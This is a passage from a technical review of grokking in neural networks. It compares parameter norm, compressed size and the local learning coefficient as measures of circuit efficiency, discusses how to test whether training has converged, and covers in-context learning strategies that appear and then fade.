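Random labels are an imperfect stand-in for memorising real sums. With real sums, a memorising circuit could store a pair (a, b) and its mirror image (b, a) as one item. Random labels prevent this, so they could overstate the parameter norm that memorisation needs. The effect should be small near the critical size, because a random set of 1,000 pairs includes both members of only about 39 mirror-image couples, and storing each couple as one item would reduce the number of items by about 4%. The difference could be larger if networks memorise real sums differently when a generalising circuit is also present, which the random-label experiment can't rule out.

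Shah has acknowledged that the team also expected real networks to follow the model's power law, in which κ sets the relationship between logits and parameter norm. Nearly all their evidence contradicted it, though he said confounding factors might have hidden the relationship. Without the power law, the formula for w_G / w_M can't reliably predict how much of each circuit remains. The critical dataset size doesn't depend on this formula, because finding it only requires comparing the norms of the two circuits at the same logits.

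Varma told Filan that one possible quantitative test would be to use the measured efficiencies to predict the size of the gap between training and test loss at any n. If logits grow slowly enough with norm, some memorisation should remain even at large n and leave a small gap, which Varma said does occur.

The model also simplifies by treating the circuits as separate mechanisms whose logits add up. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" in the same interview, because the two circuits share many large parameters. Researchers therefore can't divide a mixed network's norm cleanly between them, so the efficiency measurements used networks with only one kind of circuit.

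Varma and colleagues consider their theory's biggest limitation to be its reliance on weight decay, since networks can grok without it, as in Power and colleagues' million-update run. They suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why grokking slows as weight decay gets weaker but still happens without it. The suggestion also implies that ungrokking should occur in networks that grokked without weight decay. Varma agreed with this prediction in the interview but reported no test of it.

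The usual norm can also be the wrong one to compare. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) includes a problem in which the solution with the smallest squared norm fits the training data but doesn't generalise, so ranking solutions by squared norm would favour memorisation. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the entries of the solution without making more of them zero, and generalising requires a penalty on their absolute values. The theorem behind the two-circuit model covers other norms too, so an experimenter should use the one that training penalises.

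### Parameter norms in 2026 experiments

More recent experiments support the distinction between a network's norm and the time it takes to generalise, although they measure the norm at or before the test crossing rather than at convergence. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, networks with ReLU and GELU activations generalised at almost the same average parameter size (0.0219 and 0.0225), but the ReLU networks took 180,000 updates, 6.9 times as many as the GELU networks. A smaller network generalised at 0.0695, so the norm was not the same for every architecture.

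In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold with weight decay fixed at 3. The crossing time changed sevenfold, while the norm at the crossing stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. Weaker weight decay raised this norm to about 55 at a decay of 1 and 63 at 0.3. The norm also rose with the modulus, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97.

These studies compare norms without holding the logits fixed, so they don't measure circuit efficiency. Weaker weight decay lets the same circuit have larger parameters and larger logits, so a norm of 63 instead of 49 doesn't mean the circuit is less efficient. The results show that networks can generalise at nearly the same norm after very different numbers of updates.

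Kataria tracked the norm in 20 networks, 14 of which had a clear gap between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. The norm at memorisation didn't predict the crossing time (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. With 14 networks, a true correlation of 0.5 could easily have gone unnoticed, so the low correlation is only weak evidence that the norm at memorisation makes no difference.

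### Generalising while the norm rises

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) challenge the theory most directly. They report networks that generalise with less than the critical amount of data, no weight decay and a rising parameter norm. They first trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the table for addition or subtraction mod 113 until it generalised. They then used this network as a teacher for a new network, the student, on the same operation mod 107. The student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to different answers, a method called knowledge distillation.

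Networks didn't generalise from 25% or less of the mod-107 table without a teacher, but with one they generalised from 25% and even 20%. Singh and colleagues describe 25% as the critical threshold below which generalisation is impossible, citing Varma and colleagues among others. But Varma and colleagues estimated the critical dataset size at 4–8% of the table, and their run with 1,532 examples, or 12%, reached 100% test accuracy after 18 million updates. Singh and colleagues trained on 20% of the table for at most 30,000 iterations, so their threshold is the amount of data needed to generalise within a limited number of iterations.

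The students' success doesn't show that networks can generalise below the critical dataset size either. Even 20% of the mod-107 table is about 2,290 examples, well above the 500 to 1,000 estimated for the slightly larger mod-113 table. The teacher's probabilities also give the student information that isn't in the labels, so n no longer measures all the data available to it.

The results on norm are more relevant. When Singh and colleagues trained students without weight decay, the students generalised even though their norm rose continuously. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking, and cite this as evidence against circuit efficiency. The result contradicts any claim that the norm must fall. But Varma and colleagues had already accepted that networks can grok without weight decay, and their definition of efficiency compares norms at equal logits.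 Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its logits, so its norm can rise even if its generalising circuit is more efficient.

The evidence for generalisation without weight decay also comes from networks trained with a teacher. When Singh and colleagues trained networks without a teacher on 30% of the table, only those with weight decay generalised within 15,000 iterations. They could have tested circuit efficiency directly by comparing the parameter norm of a generalising student with that of a network that had memorised the same number of random labels, with both producing equally large correct logits.

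Singh and colleagues also took a network that had learned addition mod 113 and trained it on the mod-107 table. Its accuracy on the old task quickly collapsed unless they used distillation. The collapse is catastrophic forgetting rather than ungrokking, because the new table contains different answers. With distillation, the network did well on the new task even with 10% of the table, about 1,145 examples. This is consistent with a critical dataset size well below 25%, but the teacher and the earlier training may also have helped.

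## Other measures of a finished circuit

Researchers can also compare finished circuits by how far a network can shrink without losing performance, or by how quickly its loss rises when its parameters change. Like parameter norm, these measures don't depend on the number of updates, but the three can rank the same two solutions differently.

### Where parameter norm can mislead

Some changes to a network's weights alter their norm but not the network's outputs. For example, if a hidden neuron squares its input, doubling its incoming weights makes its output four times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by four cancels this. If each set of weights started with a squared norm of 1, the total rises from 2 to about 4.06.

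Weight decay limits this problem because it favours the split with the smallest total, which for this neuron is about 1.89. Networks that have converged under weight decay should be close to that split. Without weight decay, or before convergence, the norm partly reflects how training happened to divide the weights between layers.

A constraint other than weight norm can also determine which solution training reaches. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in Gaussian processes, which have no network weights and predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. Training adjusts settings such as how quickly the similarity between two inputs falls with distance. Grokking disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the complexity term from the training objective, so it depended on a penalty on something other than a network's weight norm.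 They suggest that grokking may be possible in any model whose training balances error against complexity.

### Description length

A network's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the smallest sum of this length and the number of bits needed to specify the data using the network.

A network that memorises sums mod 113 has to store log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits per answer, so it is no smaller than a plain list of answers. A network that adds has a fixed size however many sums it answers. If that size is 10,000 bits, the adding network is smaller once there are more than about 1,470 examples. This threshold resembles the critical dataset size, but it compares circuits by their size in bits instead of their norm.

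Miller and colleagues note that penalising the squared norm is equivalent to minimising a description length if every parameter has the same fixed precision, but the two measures can disagree when precision varies. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) write the information in a parameter as the logarithm of the ratio of its range to its precision. A parameter between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01 holds about 6.6 bits, and so does one between 0 and 0.1 in steps of 0.001. Weight decay reduces the range, but a network can keep the same information by using finer steps, and DeMoss and colleagues report that this happens in practice.

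No general method can compute the shortest possible description, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound. Compressing the raw parameters reveals little, because random noise from initialisation and training takes up most of the file. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify the network first:

1. They replace weight matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only the strongest patterns. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, while a rank-10 approximation takes 6,400 numbers.
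2. They round every number to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is called quantisation.
3. If the loss has changed by less than a chosen tolerance, they compress the result with the standard program bzip2 and record the file size.
4. An automatic search tries other ranks and step sizes, and they keep the smallest file.

Each attempt requires a loss evaluation and a compression, but no retraining. Tracking the size throughout training means repeating the whole search at every checkpoint.

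One of the training methods adds random noise to the parameters whenever the network computes an output, though the measurement itself doesn't use noise. The network then can't rely on parameter digits finer than the noise, so rounding can later remove those digits with little effect on performance.

They applied this to small transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division mod 113 from 20% or 30% of the table. In networks trained with weight decay, noise and a penalty on rank, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. Networks trained without any regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high. The rise and fall appeared at several tolerances.

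However, this training method directly encourages networks to become compressible, since it penalises rank and makes rounding easier. The fall in size is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if training had done neither. The result also depends on good compression. With rounding alone, the estimated sizes were about twice as large, and the rise and fall didn't appear for networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

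The measure doesn't completely avoid the rescaling problem either. DeMoss and colleagues round all parameters with the same step size, so scaling one layer up and another down changes how much detail each layer loses.

They also used the sizes in a formula that bounds test error by training error plus roughly √(size / 2n). With 2,550 training examples, the second term exceeds 1 for any network larger than about 5,100 bits. All of their networks were too large for the bound to be useful.

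### Same features, different compressibility

Two networks can reach the same accuracy with the same kind of circuit and still differ in how much they can be compressed. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on 70% of the addition table mod 113. They kept the data, architecture and weight decay fixed and scaled the starting weights by different factors. Large starting weights led to grokking, and small ones led to steady learning, in which test accuracy follows training accuracy without a long delay.

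Both routes produced neurons that each mainly used the sine and cosine of one frequency. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured this with a ratio that equals 1/2 when a neuron's weights are split evenly between the sine and cosine of a single frequency, and is lower when the weights are spread over many frequencies. The ratio averaged 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the others.

To measure compressibility, they set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, a method called pruning, and recorded test accuracy as the pruned share rose from 0 to 1. They then computed

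compressibility = 1 / (1 − area under the accuracy curve)

If accuracy stayed at 100% until 80% of the weights had been removed and then dropped to zero, the area would be 0.8 and the compressibility would be 5. The measurement takes little compute because it requires only a series of accuracy tests on the finished network.

Smaller starting weights made the steadily trained networks more compressible but also raised their training loss. The size of the starting weights made no significant difference in the grokked networks, which were less compressible than the most compressible steadily trained networks.

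With ten times as much weight decay, some steadily trained networks could lose 95% of their weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. But their neurons no longer concentrated on single frequencies, so these networks don't have the same features in a more compact form.

The difference between the two routes also disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. In a second task, classifying simulated magnets as ordered or disordered, compressibility had no clear relationship with the starting weights. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how compact their circuits are, but grokking doesn't always produce less compact ones.

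Pruning measures how many weights a network can do without, not how many bits the remaining weights take. The result also depends on the relative sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. With the ReLU activation these networks use, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, but pruning removes the outgoing weights sooner.

In modular addition, compressibility peaked soon after generalisation, at 67% above its final level in the grokking runs and 50% above it in the steady runs. Measuring at the test crossing time could therefore overstate how compressible the finished network is.

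### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly loss rises around a solution. (Many papers, and the formulas for crossing times above, use the same letter for weight decay.) It comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. Consider all the parameter settings near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε. As ε shrinks, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

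volume of these settings ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can take any value, and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. A low λ means many nearby settings do almost as well as the solution.

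Directions that only rescale a neuron don't change the loss, so they add nothing to λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for λ in two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. For a typical exact solution in one of these networks, with 1,024 hidden neurons and 162,816 parameters, λ is 80,896, which is half the number of parameters left after subtracting one rescaling direction per neuron.

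For most trained networks, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling. They start at the solution and take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a pull towards the starting point keeps the parameters nearby. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at the solution)

where β controls how strongly the sampling prefers low loss. Cullen and colleagues ran three chains of 700 steps each, or 2,100 steps per estimate, and trained for 100,000 epochs with a checkpoint every 100. Estimating λ at all 1,000 checkpoints would take about 2.1 million steps, more than twice as many as the training itself.

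Finding good sampling settings takes extra computation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) searched a 5 × 5 grid of settings for a network learning addition mod 53. It used nβ = 2, while Cullen and colleagues used 30 on the same task, so estimates from the two papers aren't directly comparable. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes measuring λ as "extremely non-trivial". Cullen and colleagues kept their sampling settings fixed and compared estimates with each other rather than relying on their absolute values.

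### Free energy and dataset size

In Bayesian learning, the free energy F determines which of two solutions is more probable given n examples. Leaving out smaller terms,

F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss per example. The solution with the lower F has more probability around it. Suppose solution A has L = 0.02 and λ = 5, and solution B has L = 0 and λ = 20:

| n | F for A | F for B | Preferred |
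|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.5 | 138.2 | A |
| 6,600 | 176.0 | 175.9 | nearly equal |
| 20,000 | 449.5 | 198.1 | B |

The preference switches from A to B where 0.02n = 15 ln n, near n = 6,600. With fewer examples, A's small errors add less to the total than B's higher λ does, but the error term grows in proportion to n, while the λ term grows only logarithmically. The formula doesn't contain the number of updates, so the switch comes at the same n whether training would take a thousand updates or a million to find B.

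Parameter norm can still affect the crossing. If the Bayesian prior is a standard normal distribution for each parameter, each solution's free energy also includes half its squared norm. This term favours small norms, as weight decay does, but doesn't grow with n. If it were 10 larger for B than for A, the crossing would move from about 6,600 to about 7,160.

### Transitions in n and transitions during training

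When the preferred solution changes as n grows, the same change does not have to happen during training. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in its main solutions the arrowheads are the corners of a regular polygon.

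The pentagon leaves out one input, while the hexagon represents all six:

| Solution | L | λ | Half the squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The hexagon has to fix three more parameters than the pentagon, which raises λ by 3/2. Their free energies are equal at n = 601. Without the norm term, they would be equal at about n = 445, so the smaller terms can matter a lot when n is small. Chen and colleagues then sampled parameters from the Bayesian posterior for different values of n. The samples switched from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction.

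In their main training experiments, they kept n at 1,000 and started near four-sided solutions, to make transitions easier to observe. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known polygons and then dropped suddenly, and each drop came with a rise in the estimated λ. But they never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though their formula makes the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable at n = 1,000. The two solutions may be too far apart for gradient descent to cross easily, or parameters with high loss may separate them.

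Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transition need not be related. They propose a weaker hypothesis, that for each transition during training, a matching transition between the same solutions occurs as n grows. Their calculations support this for six of the eight training transitions they observed and are inconclusive for the other two, whose matching transitions would occur at very small n.

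Grokking doesn't fit this pattern easily. In the polygon experiments, loss fell while λ rose, so a larger n could change which solution had the lower free energy. In grokking, both solutions have a training loss near zero. If the generalising solution has a lower λ and a lower norm, it has the lower free energy at every n. Free energy would give a critical dataset size only if the memorising solution's λ or norm grew with n. Cullen and colleagues therefore use free energy only to rank solutions for a fixed dataset, and treat the time it takes to move between them as a separate question about training.

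### Estimates of λ on modular addition

Cullen and colleagues estimated λ during training on addition mod 53, using 100 seeds. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy increased, while training accuracy hardly changed. The sampling used only the training data, so λ can track generalisation without a test set.

λ kept falling after accuracy levelled off, until it reached a plateau. The total curvature of the loss, another common measure of how sharply loss rises, fell with λ during generalisation but then began to increase. Ranking networks by curvature could therefore produce a different order from ranking them by λ, especially late in training.

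The fall in λ is an experimental finding that the paper's formulas don't predict. For the network with 1,024 neurons, the formula for memorisation gives a λ of at most 27,136, well below the 80,896 for a typical exact solution. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only directions in the second. The higher figure also holds only if all neurons are distinct. If duplication left fewer than about 340 distinct neurons, λ would drop below 27,136. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may have a lower λ than their formula gives.

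Final estimates of λ also grew in proportion to network width, although networks of every width eventually generalised. A higher λ in a wider network therefore doesn't show that the network failed to find a generalising circuit. Comparing λ between circuits is safer when their networks have the same width.

*Less is More* (2025) instead estimates how many dimensions a network's internal representations occupy locally. On modular addition, this number dropped in runs that grokked. It rose and then stayed mostly flat in two runs that trained on 10% and 15% of the table and didn't generalise in the time allowed.

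### Where the measures disagree

Parameter norm, compressed size and λ have all fallen around the time of generalisation in runs with weight decay, though in different experiments. That doesn't make them interchangeable, and Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relationship between estimated λ and compressibility in their networks. This may be because λ depends on small changes around a solution, while pruning sets many weights to zero at once. Sampling error in the λ estimates could also hide a relationship.

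All of these measures still require comparing circuits at equal logits. When a network already answers correctly, larger logits can make its loss less sensitive to rounding or to small parameter changes, so its compressed size and estimated λ may both fall even if the algorithm hasn't changed. Cullen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training with squared error, which gives each output a fixed target.

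Compressed size and λ could also help to interpret Singh and colleagues' student networks, which generalised while their norm rose. If a student had a smaller compressed size and a lower λ than a memorising network with equally large logits, its rising norm would be poor evidence that it had found a more complex solution.

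## Comparing circuits when training has not converged

Parameter norm, compressed size and the local learning coefficient describe a network at one moment in training. An experimenter who wants to use them to rank circuits at convergence first has to show that training has converged, and a single run is rarely enough to show this.

### Why a flat loss is not enough

In Varma and colleagues' model of two circuits, the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights, w_G + w_M. If this sum is 6 and the other values come from their grokking simulation, the training loss is 0.245 however the weight is divided between the circuits. When all the weight is on the memorising circuit, every test answer is wrong. Moving weight until the generalising circuit has eight times as much as the memorising one makes every test answer right and reduces the weight-decay penalty from 0.198 to 0.046. Plotting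 the parameter norm next to the loss would therefore help an experimenter detect this shift.

A flat norm doesn't prove convergence either. Varma and colleagues' run with 1,532 examples generalised only after a plateau of 10 million updates. Its test loss then rose again around update 32 million, and they don't know why. They suspect that a task has several generalising circuits and that the more efficient ones take longer to learn. If so, a network could seem to have converged while a more efficient circuit is still too weak to affect any of the curves.

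The learning-rate schedule can also flatten a curve. If the learning rate falls to zero by the end of the run, the parameters stop changing even if the balance between circuits has not settled.

### Training from two starting points

A more informative test is to train on the same n examples twice, once from random parameters and once from a network that already generalises. On an arithmetic table, the procedure is:

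1. Set aside the test pairs, then train a network on all the other pairs until it answers the test pairs correctly.
2. Draw n training examples from the pairs outside the test set.
3. Train on these n examples from both starting points, with the same constant learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and with the optimiser's running averages reset.
4. Compare test accuracy, training loss and parameter norm at several widely spaced updates, using several seeds.

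Keeping the test pairs out of the first step matters most when weight decay is weak, because a network that trained on them could still have their answers memorised, which would look like generalisation.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose n is 1,400 on addition mod 113, training accuracy is 100% throughout, and the training loss of the randomly started networks looks flat from update 50,000 on. Each figure is a mean over five seeds, and the seeds differ by up to three percentage points.

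| Updates | Test accuracy from random parameters | Test accuracy from a generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 99% |
| 1 million | 3% | 91% |
| 10 million | 58% | 90% |
| 30 million | 89% | 90% |

After a million updates, the results from the two starts differ by 88 points, so they still depend on the starting point or the length of training. Neither run alone is enough to tell where training converges. The random start would suggest that memorisation wins at this n, while the other start would suggest that the network keeps most of its ability to add. By 30 million updates the gap is smaller than the spread between seeds, which supports convergence at about 90%.

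Agreement between two networks doesn't prove that they have converged. Both could be on the same plateau, or there could be a more efficient circuit that neither has learned. Two networks with 100% test accuracy may also have different circuits, with different norms and amounts of leftover memorisation, so the procedure also compares loss and norm.

If a gap doesn't close, training from one starting point may be very slow, or it may be stuck at a solution that gradient descent can't leave. Longer runs can reveal slow training if the gap shrinks, but they can't prove that a network is stuck. If the gap remains, as with Varma and colleagues' networks, the experimenter can say which start led to the lower loss but should report the final balance separately for each.

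### Large initial weights without weight decay

Without weight decay, the two starting points may never lead to the same result. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) shows how this can happen with a small "student" network that learned to imitate a "teacher" network of the same shape. The student trained on 100 examples for 100,000 updates, starting from its usual initial weights multiplied by either 2 or 0.5. An output counted as correct if its error was below 0.01.

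| Starting weights | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.03 | Weight decay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | did not generalise | generalised late | generalised sooner |
| Halved | generalised quickly | generalised quickly | generalised quickly |

They explain this by measuring the lowest training loss the student could reach at each fixed weight norm. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was lowest near the usual starting norm and rose on either side. A student that starts with a large norm therefore soon reaches a nearby solution that fits the training set but generalises badly. The training gradient there is almost zero, so the student stays there unless something else moves it.

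If weight decay is the only such influence, the time it takes to shrink the norm enough for the student to generalise is inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, so it grows without limit as the decay approaches zero. The experiments showed this inverse relationship, which is similar to the one in Truong and colleagues' formula for the gap.

The doubled student without weight decay may well have converged, meaning that further training would change almost nothing. But a halved student trained on the same examples reached a different result. With such a recipe, the solution at convergence depends on the starting scale as well as on n, so the experimenter has to state both.

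Liu and colleagues produced similar delays on ordinary data. A network trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset grokked when they enlarged its starting weights. On modular arithmetic, where networks often grok from standard starting weights, they almost eliminated the delay by holding the weight norm at a small value.

Weight decay isn't always necessary, however. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with starting weights three times the usual size and no weight decay, test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 updates. They infer that something else in training acted as a regulariser. That effect may depend on the optimiser, so a comparison of circuits trained without weight decay may partly reflect the choice of optimiser. Repeating the experiment with a second optimiser would show how much the result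 depends on that choice.

### When the arithmetic runs out of digits

Rounding can also halt training before the balance between circuits has settled. Networks often train in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds 1 + x to 1 when x is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, so when the correct answer has the largest logit, it contributes exactly 1 to the softmax sum.

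On the mod-113 table, suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the other 112 by 22. With the correct logit's term in the softmax denominator scaled to 1, the other terms add about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the sum rounds to 1. The computed loss for that example is exactly zero, and so is the gradient on its correct logit. The gradients on the wrong logits are tiny but not zero.

Without weight decay, logits can keep growing until rounding nearly eliminates the training signal, and the loss then flattens because of the number format's limited precision. Weight decay usually prevents this by keeping the logits smaller. Continuing the run from the same checkpoint in 64-bit arithmetic is one way to check for the problem, because the same rounding then occurs only when the correct logit leads the others by about 42. If test accuracy or the balance between circuits starts to change again, the run had not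 converged.

### In-context learning: tasks and training time

A comparison of circuits should include the number of updates when the question is which circuit a network uses after a given amount of training. Developers usually stop training when they reach a set budget, and the circuit the network uses at that point determines how it behaves. Researchers have studied this closely for in-context learning, in which a network infers a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters.

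In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on a limited set of linear regression tasks. Each task is defined by eight hidden weights. The prompt gives up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output equal to the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it.

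The network can do this in two ways. A memorising strategy averages the hidden lists from training, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. Ridge regression estimates the list from the prompt alone, so it also works on new tasks. The memorising strategy has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so lowering the training loss should favour it.

With few tasks, the networks memorised, and with many they behaved like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then doubled the training on the same tasks. The longer training moved the network away from ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, and closer to it when there were 32,768 or more.

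Doubling the batch size had nearly the same effect as doubling the number of updates. Since every prompt used new inputs and noise, both changes doubled the number of distinct prompts. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the number of prompts is the key factor, so even here the number of updates alone may not determine the strategy.

They also checked whether the networks trained on many tasks had not trained for long enough to memorise them. In a smaller transformer trained on up to 1,024 tasks, the predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The number of updates before this turn was roughly proportional to the number of tasks raised to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks nearly doubled it. With more than 1,024 tasks, the predictions were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million updates, although this formula predicts an earlier turn. The researchers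 take this as evidence of a real difference in how the networks learn. But they note that training was finite and that the decay in the learning rate could by itself have prevented a turn.

### Does memorisation eventually win?

A later theory, from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues' *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), predicts that a model will end up memorising if training lasts long enough. They studied three tasks: linear regression, a classification task based on work by Nguyen and Reddy (2024), and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In the urn task, the memorising strategy is to compare the draws with urns from training, while the generalising strategy is only to count the balls of each type.

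They treat training as a gradual choice between the two strategies:

log odds of memorising = γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here t is the number of updates, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK measures how much more complex the memorising strategy is, based on the compressed size of its code and stored tasks. The constants γ and α, and a power applied to the complexities, are fitted to the networks' predictions. (α doesn't refer to weight decay here.)

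Early in training, t is small and the simpler generalising strategy has the advantage. As t grows, the lower loss of the memorising strategy counts for more, and the two are equally likely when

t = (ΔK / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks raises ΔK because the memorising strategy has more to store. It also lowers ΔL because the two strategies' predictions become more alike. Both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK/ΔL would make the switch come four times as late. With enough tasks, ΔL could become so small that the switch would not happen in any realistic amount of training.

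Across 72 combinations of task and network settings, the predicted and measured balances had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The measure of complexity is rough, though. In three of the classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalising strategy by five to make the theory fit.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks with many tasks only move towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues measured the network's distance to each strategy separately, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured which strategy it was closer to. This measure kept shifting towards memorisation even with 256 or 512 tasks, although those networks generalised throughout 100,000 updates.

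A network can move closer to the generalising strategy even as its relative position shifts towards the memorising one. Suppose, with invented distances, that it starts 0.5 from the generalising strategy and 0.9 from the memorising one, and ends 0.2 and 0.4 away. It is now closer to both, but the gap between the two distances has halved from 0.4 to 0.2. Wurgaft and colleagues think such a network would probably switch to memorising eventually, but this is an extrapolation, and their own runs with a constant learning rate often levelled off before memorisation took over completely. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some networks closer to the predicted path, but the effect was fragile. In one regression experiment, it worked with 500 warm-up updates and failed with 5,000.

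If they are right, the number of tasks at which a network switches strategy depends on the training budget, just as the amount of data needed for an arithmetic table does. Weight decay also matters, because Raventós and colleagues found that increasing it lowered the number of tasks needed for ridge regression. Strong enough weight decay might make the generalising strategy the better solution at convergence too, which the formula above doesn't account for.

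Some comparisons also need more than two strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues report that *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) identified four strategies in networks trained on a mixture of random sequences called Markov chains. The strategies differ in whether they rely on the training tasks and whether they use single symbols or pairs.

### A strategy that appears and then fades

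In-context learning can disappear even when it solves the training task well. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each prompt showed eight labelled characters, three of them from the same class as the one to be labelled. The network could copy the label from the prompt. It could also memorize the label for each class, because the labels never changed during training.

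To separate in-context learning from memory, the network was tested on prompts that randomly relabelled the classes as 0 or 1, so that only in-context learning could help. Accuracy on these prompts rose and then fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Accuracy on prompts without the relevant class, which require memory, slowly increased.

An earlier study with the same settings stopped training after 500,000 updates, before in-context learning peaked, so its results showed no decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million updates. In-context learning declined more slowly when the training data had more classes, so a temporary strategy could look permanent in a short run on varied data.

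Adding a penalty on the squared norm seemed to eliminate the decline within the time tested, though very strong penalties brought it back. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs a smaller norm than memory. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this, with in-context learning as the generalising circuit. The experiment is consistent with that, but Singh and colleagues didn't compare the norms of the two circuits at equal logits.

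Singh and colleagues propose that the circuits compete for space in the network's internal representations. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, as this predicts. Greater width consistently helped networks trained to use only memory, but it did not consistently help those trained to use only in-context learning, so the slower decline probably doesn't come from width improving in-context learning itself.

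### Circuits that share parts

Competition doesn't explain why in-context learning appears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the two strategies also help each other. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on 12,800 classes, with two labelled characters in each prompt.

In the hybrid strategy that eventually took over, the network had memorized which label belonged to each character but could use this memory only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the experimenters swapped the two labels in the prompt, a network using in-context learning output the swapped label, and one using the hybrid output the memorized label. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, or roughly updates 94,000 to 625,000. The balance between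 them reversed over that period, so measurements near its beginning and near its end would rank the two strategies in opposite orders.

The second layer hardly changed during the reversal. Earlier versions of the network behaved the same when given that layer's final parameters, except at the very start of training. The first layer changed from copying information about the previous item to attending to the current one. When the experimenters fixed the first layer at an earlier state, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

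Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that as the hybrid slowly grows, it builds a second layer that in-context learning can use. In their setting, in-context learning could not form quickly without it. The time a circuit takes to form may therefore depend on what else the network is learning, and an experiment that trains each circuit separately would not show this.

Their account is partly compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' theory, since it describes how the parameters change and the theory predicts when behaviour changes. But Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the early appearance of in-context learning to its simplicity, while the explanation from the two-layer experiments is shared parts. Training on data that supports only in-context learning, without changing the complexity of the strategy, could help to separate the two explanations. If in-context learning then formed much later,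 simplicity alone would not explain why it appears early.

In-context learning did persist in one version of the experiment, where the relevant character in the prompt was identical to the one to be labelled. This training data removed the hybrid's long-run advantage. The result supports treating final preference and speed of learning as separate properties, even for circuits that share a layer.

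### What a stopped run can establish

A run that ends early still shows which circuit dominated at its last update, under that recipe and with that n. If tests of the network's internals find a generalising circuit at update 20,000, n examples and 20,000 updates were enough to learn it. If they find none, the run shows only that the circuit had not become detectable by then.

Claims about permanence need more evidence. For example, "The network memorises at this n" should read "the network had memorised by update 20,000 and had not generalised". Similarly, seeing in-context learning at the end of a run doesn't show that it would survive further training.

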